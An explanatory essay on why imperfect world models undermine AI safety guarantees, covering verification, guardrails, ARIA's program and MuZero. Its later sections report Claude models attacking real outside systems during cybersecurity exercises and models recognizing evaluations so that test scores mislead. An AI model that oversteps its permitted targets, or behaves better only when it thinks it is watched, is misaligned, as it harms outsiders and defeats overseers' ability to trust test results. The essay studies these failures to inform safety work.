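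The monitor measures mismatch, as Koos and colleagues did in robot trials, but it does so during operation, so it must warn early enough for the vehicle to respond. If the delivery vehicle estimates friction from how its wheels slip during braking, it detects the patch too late. It would have to recognize the patch from at least 10 meters away, perhaps with a camera, and would then depend on the model that interprets the camera's images.

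Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show, a step or two ahead, that the backup controller could still bring the system to safety. This is much easier than proving that the main controller is safe, but the proof again relies on a world model. If that model also puts friction at 0.5 or more, the proof will wrongly show that the backup can stop the vehicle within 10 meters on the slippery patch.

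One advantage of the backup is that no search selected it for scoring well in the model, just as none had selected the random wanderers in the IRIDIA swarm experiment. Designers can also verify the backup under weaker assumptions than the main controller, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars. In the braking example, the backup would have to stop in time at a friction coefficient of 0.3, which would limit the main controller to 7.7 m/s.

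The case for short periods rests on simple arithmetic. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001, this is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Dividing 1,000 steps into 100 short periods doesn't change the total, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is also about 37%. The benefit comes from checking the real situation before each new period, much as Janner and colleagues limited errors by starting short rollouts from real states. But a proof that covers only a short period misses any harm that takes longer to appear.

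The formula requires ε to hold for the policy that will actually run. Suppose one road segment in a thousand is slippery, and engineers estimate ε from ordinary driving. If one of those segments is a frozen pond that looks like a shortcut in the model, the planner may choose it on every trip. Only a limit on the model's worst error anywhere, as in the safe-horizon formula, would rule this out.

### Who establishes that the model is sound?

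A proof from the laws of physics can establish that the braking equation is right for a level road, but someone has to measure the friction of a particular street, and that measurement limits the guarantee. If the proof bounds the risk at p when its assumptions hold, and the assumptions fail with probability q, the total risk can be as high as about p + q. Suppose p is one in a million and the proof assumes friction of at least 0.5. If engineers measure friction at 299 randomly chosen places and always find at least 0.5, they can be 95% confident only that q is at most about 1%, so the bound on the total risk for a randomly chosen stop is also about 1%.

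The proof reduces the work, because engineers can measure friction without crashing any vehicles. But they still need real tests, and those tests have to cover the places where the planner will send the vehicle.

Safety engineers also distinguish a good prediction from a justified claim of safety. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that current world models learn to predict likely futures but usually contain no explicit statement of their assumptions or operating limits. A self-driving car tested under certain visibility conditions has to keep checking that those conditions hold, and work out how safety is affected when they don't.

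Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* describes a framework that requires the deployer to show that a learned model is valid for its intended use before anyone trusts a system trained or tested in it. Another question in the framework is whether anyone has tested transfer independently. Independence matters because a deployer gains from permissive assumptions. In the braking example, raising the assumed friction from 0.3 to 0.5 makes every delivery vehicle 29% faster.

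Stanford Law School also warns that an error in a shared model affects every certification based on it. If a whole industry verified its vehicles against the same friction table, an error in that table could cause them all to fail at once on icy roads.

### Checking every plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that evaluates an AI's proposed action using many theories of the world instead of a single model. Each theory has a probability, which rises or falls as data comes in, and gives its own estimate of the chance that the action will cause harm. The guardrail uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

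Suppose the delivery vehicle wants to drive at 9.9 m/s and the guardrail has three theories.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of overshooting |
|---|---|---|
| Friction is never below 0.5 | 90% | 0% |
| There are some icy patches | 8% | 30% |
| Ice is widespread | 2% | 90% |

The probability-weighted average chance of overshooting is 4.2%, so a guardrail that used this average and allowed up to 5% would approve the speed. The cautious guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps the first two theories and estimates the risk at 30%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three and estimates the risk at 90%.

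Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk for every action at every moment. An optimizer therefore can't defeat this guarantee by searching through more actions.

But the true theory has to be on the list. If no theory includes ice, the guardrail can assign nearly all the probability to a theory that fits all the data and is wrong about the patch. A long list can make the guardrail too cautious, because the true theory may start with a very low probability. If that probability is one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00000005, so the guardrail has to account for extremely unlikely theories and may reject almost everything.

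Their experiment shows this conflict. An agent played a ten-lever gambling machine that exploded if a payout was too high, so the best levers were also the most dangerous. The payouts followed one of 1,024 equally likely rules, and the guardrail's list included the true one. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average. A 95% guarantee would have required α below about 0.00005, which is close enough to 0 that the guardrail would have rejected almost every action.

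Even a guardrail that used the true risks allowed many explosions when it approved any action with up to a 10% risk. An agent that takes 25 actions in a row, each with a 10% risk, has a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, since there are far too many theories to list. The agent might then learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator, which Bengio and colleagues name as an open problem. The theorem protects against such a search only if the estimates are exact.

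### A predictor without goals of its own

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since developed the proposal into a design called Scientist AI. Its central part is a predictor that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true, given its data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the worry that training might produce a predictor that deliberately underestimates harm.

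The paper argues that a predictor would have to get many answers wrong in a coordinated way to cause serious harm. Such predictors should be very rare among those with a similar training score, and training would not favor them because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The main theorem puts the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor at no more than C · R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of the training score and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small but does not measure them.

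The theorem concerns the predictor's honesty, and an honest predictor can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the best conclusions that could be drawn from the data, and say that whether those conclusions recognize the real hazards is a separate question. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

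Model exploitation falls within those exclusions. A predictor's unintentional mistakes are scattered, so they are unlikely to add up to a disaster by chance. But an agent that searches for plans the guardrail will approve can pick out the mistakes that suit its plan, and mistakes selected this way can add up to a disaster even though the predictor didn't coordinate them. This gap matters for LawZero because its immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models.

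Tests of simpler guardrails give reason for caution. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that used a world model to predict the consequences of their actions. Across seven models and two test environments, relying more on the predictions did not steadily improve safety, and it sometimes reduced the number of tasks completed. Predictions were much less reliable when they looked further ahead. Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so a guardrail can make an agent safer without an accurate world model. Agents also broke safety rules after receiving correct predictions, so checking the predictions didn't solve the problem.

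### ARIA changes course

Safeguarded AI, a research program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of guaranteed safe AI. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, ARIA canceled the part of the program that would have trained specialized AI systems for this work. David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the needed abilities anyway. The program would instead expand its tools for writing models and checking proofs. Its leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids,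 water systems and air traffic control.

The revised plan followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the new director, wrote that the program had moved £18 million from training AI to building tools. Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Software is a favorable case for such proofs because people design the system that the model describes. Ammann cites an earlier American program in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. But even a model of software can leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. A proof about software normally depends on memory keeping what the program stores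 in it, but in an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so rapidly that values in neighboring cells change.

The plan still includes physical systems, for which Ammann describes the same combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup. According to the plan, verification of scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate, may have to establish consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so a proof based on it would need separate evidence that the model's predictions are correct.

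Ammann also accepts much of Hatfield-Dodds's argument about moving the problem. As AI takes over the work of finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully. The program is funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

Such review matters more if AI systems also help write the world models. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker is much harder to fool than an ordinary software test, because a proof has to cover every case. But the checker does not check whether the proof's assumptions are true. Suppose a company wants its vehicles to travel at 9.9 m/s and asks an AI for several draft models of the road. The plan is rejected under a draft that assumes a friction of at least 0.3, but can be proved safe under one that assumes at least 0.5. If the company keeps the second draft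 because it gets the plan approved, it has optimized the world model as well as the speed, and the verifier will not detect that.

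## Where does the comparison with evolutionary robotics break down?

In chess and Go, very powerful optimizers have trained inside a model without the simulator exploitation seen in evolutionary robotics. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any human. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that AlphaZero had a perfect simulator, which computed the position after each move, listed the legal moves and recognized the end of a game. Programmers could write a complete simulator because the rules of these games fully determine the result of every move.

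A perfect model has no errors to select for, so a longer search can only find better candidates. The safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* grows without limit as the model's worst-case error approaches zero. AlphaZero had a perfect model of its games but could still misjudge a position, because its search usually stopped before the end of the game and a neural network estimated who would win from there. But every training game ended in a real win, loss or draw, and the program used those results to correct the network. A simulated robot trial also produces a result, but that result includes the simulator's errors.

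Chess and Go therefore show that strong search is not dangerous in itself. They support the use of proofs in fields where people write the rules, as in much of software, but they don't show that search is safe when the model depends on physical measurements, such as the friction of a floor.

### A learned model that real play keeps correcting

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, is harder for the pessimist to explain than AlphaZero because it had to learn its model. It predicted only the reward, the likely winner or future score, and the move its own search would choose, rather than the next board or screen. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

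Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how well MuZero's learned model worked in longer searches. In Go, MuZero did as well as a program with the perfect simulator, even when it searched for ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, performance stopped improving at about 100 imagined continuations per move and fell slightly in much longer searches. They suggest that the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

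Large errors did not last, because MuZero kept playing the real game. Every 1,000 training steps, it started using its latest network to play more games, and it trained on the results. If a mistake in the model made a move rank highly in the search, MuZero would probably play that move and record what really happened. It used 20 billion frames of play for each Atari game, or about ten and a half years at normal speed. Another version used 200 million frames, or about 39 days, and its median score was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 2,041% for the version that used 20 billion.

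MuZero could collect this much real play because an Atari game is itself a program, which can run quickly and in many copies. The Khepera robot needed 65 hours for one simple behavior. Robot builders can copy MuZero's procedure, as *World-VLA-Loop* did on a small scale, but they can't collect as much data. Dreamer 4 used no further real play, but it stayed close to a large set of human recordings.

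MuZero's search was also more restrained than it looks. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined trained copies of MuZero on pole balancing, a moon-landing game and the Atari game Breakout. The less a policy resembled the ones that had collected the data, the worse the learned model predicted its rewards. The search avoided much of this problem by favoring moves that MuZero's policy network already considered likely. At each step it picks the move a with the largest value of

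Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the move's estimated value on a scale from 0 to 1, P(a) is the probability the policy network gives it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the network gives one move 99% and another 1%, and the first has an estimated value of 0.5. An untried move starts with a value of 0, so without added random noise the search would need about 1,600 tries before it tried the second move, whereas MuZero's searches in Atari made 50 tries each.

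The policy network learns from moves that MuZero's searches chose during real play, so a move to which it assigns high probability is usually one the model has data about. MuZero's success therefore supports combining tests of the current policy in the real environment with a search that stays near what those tests covered, but it is weak evidence about an optimizer that has neither.

### Failures that cannot be tried

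In other respects the robot experiments make the problem look too easy. When a Khepera hit a wall, the researchers saw it happen and could put the robot back and run it again. Real tests worked well as a remedy because each failure did little harm and showed that something in the simulator was wrong.

Some failures of advanced AI, such as helping someone release a dangerous virus, would be too harmful to allow even once. Showing with 95% confidence that a system causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, those trials would have a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster.

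For such failures, developers have to rely more on proofs and on restraining the optimizer, even when this greatly reduces performance. Randomization also becomes less reliable, because designers often learn from a failure which detail they forgot to vary. The remaining option is to study smaller failures of the same kind.

The AI company Anthropic did this in September 2026, when it assessed four incidents in which its Claude language models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It called them "valuable warning shots". Yet even these were hard to notice. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million received closer review.

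Language models have one advantage over robots, because researchers can restart a model from any point in a recorded session, change a sentence and see whether it acts differently. In one incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack on an outside company after recognizing that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the session from that point, the model backed away only about 5% of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Researchers can use reruns to find such tendencies without repeating the harm.

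### Which behaviors count as similar?

Koos and colleagues could group similar gaits using a few numbers, so each real trial also gave them some information about many untested gaits. There is no agreed set of numbers for grouping the behavior of an agent that writes programs, sends messages and spends money.

Grouping agents by what they did can mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 both attacked real systems, but Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed the exercise included it. Anthropic reran parts of that session with added evidence and counted how often Opus 4.7 still did anything on the company's site, even reading public pages.

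| Added to the session | Reruns with some action on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which already accepted this. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and stopped only when the evidence against this was unmistakable. The outcomes looked alike but had different causes, so we could learn little about one from a successful fix for the other.

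Without a measure of similarity, developers also can't tell which untested situation is least like the ones they have tested. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted limits. It has since added such tests, but describes designing representative tests as an open research problem.

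This weakens any plan that relies on a few well-chosen real tests, and any claim that a verifier has covered most possible situations. A neural network could measure the distance between behaviors, but a search could exploit the network's errors too. The alternative is to narrow the agent's job until a few numbers can describe it. That makes restraint more attractive, although people want general agents precisely for jobs that are not narrow.

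### When the world responds to the policy

The walls of a Khepera's arena stayed the same whatever controller the robot used, but people and markets change their behavior in response to a policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to economic models in 1976. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* summarizes the Lucas critique as the claim that a policy based on an estimated model can fail because people adapt to the policy itself.

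Suppose a navigation app has learned from past traffic that a side road takes 10 minutes and the main road takes 20. It sends 1,000 drivers down the side road. Every 50 extra cars add a minute, so the trip takes 30 minutes. The model was accurate for every day in its records, but using it to route drivers made it wrong.

The side road was well recorded, but the same choice now has different consequences. This differs from a robot entering a state for which its model has no data. The safe-horizon formula and the simulation lemma compare a model with one fixed set of real dynamics. To use them here, a designer would have to model everyone's possible reactions. An error rate measured before the policy changed would no longer apply.

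Small real-world tests can miss the problem. If the app first tried its plan on ten drivers, the trip would take 10.2 minutes and the test would look like a success. Increasing the number gradually and updating the model after each step would work better. At 250 drivers the side road would take 15 minutes, and the app could detect the growing delay while the route was still worth using. Randomizing traffic within its historical range would not help, because that range includes no days when the app sent 1,000 cars.

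Deliberate opponents can do more harm than drivers because they look for whatever a policy handles worst. AlphaZero handled opponents because the rules limited their moves and it trained against an opponent that improved along with it. Outside such games, designers can plan for the worst response they consider possible, as economists do in robust control. Worst-case models and sound overapproximations therefore become more useful when the world reacts to a policy, but also more cautious, because people have many more possible responses than a chess player has legal moves.

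### Policies that recognize a test

An evolved controller had no representation of the simulator it was in. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs behaved differently during tests only because many generations of selection had fitted them to one test environment. A current language model can write in its reasoning that an unfamiliar situation looks like a test.

OpenAI found in November 2026 that its language model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and that the two scored about the same on most alignment tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both findings from OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model.

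A language model can get worse while its test scores stay similar. Suppose a model breaks a rule only when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognizes half of its tests and breaks the rule in 2% of all tests, it breaks the rule in 4% of the situations it considers real. If a later version recognizes 80% of its tests and still breaks the rule in 2% of all tests, that rate is 10%. Mowshowitz likewise argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. But OpenAI's finding concerns recognition and does not by itself show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved better because it recognized a test.

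Test results are still harder to interpret when a model can recognize that it is being tested. The news site Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, considered low rates of misbehavior in GPT-6 Astra weak evidence in either direction because the model recognized evaluations so often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

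The Anthropic incidents involved the opposite mistake of treating a real system as a simulation. The exercises' instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Mythos 5 and the research model both discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the session, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

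Anthropic first explained the attacks by saying that Claude believed the targets were simulated, but later judged that claim too strong. When Anthropic edited the session to make the surroundings look more real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still attacked. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated may therefore have been partly an excuse for finishing the task.

Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the language model correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The results show that these language models are sometimes willing to cause harm in what they take to be a simulation, which matters because a language model can mistake reality for a simulation. The results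 don't show what the models would do if they were convinced that the people and systems were real.

The incidents don't show how common this mistake is in ordinary use. They came from seven runs of exercises that one outside partner built, in which Claude had instructions to attack a target and ran without its usual safeguards. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Two of the four incidents, including the one with Opus 4.7, did not involve a supposed simulation.

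Anthropic found no single cause, but suggests that Claude may lean toward concluding that it is in a simulation because so many of its training environments are simulations. If so, being simulated is a fixed feature of training that a policy can come to rely on, like the constant camera reading in Jakobi's example. Developers can vary how realistic a training environment looks, but they can't safely make a large share of the training real, so randomization works less well here than it did for friction or lighting.

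Changing what earns reward seems to help. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where it earned reward only by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. But Anthropic measured this in simulated scenarios too, so the improvement might be smaller in situations the language model takes to be real.

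Remedies that don't depend on how the system interprets its situation, such as monitoring during real use, therefore become more important. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Such isolation protects outsiders whether a language model recognizes a test, mistakes reality for one, or acts the same in both.
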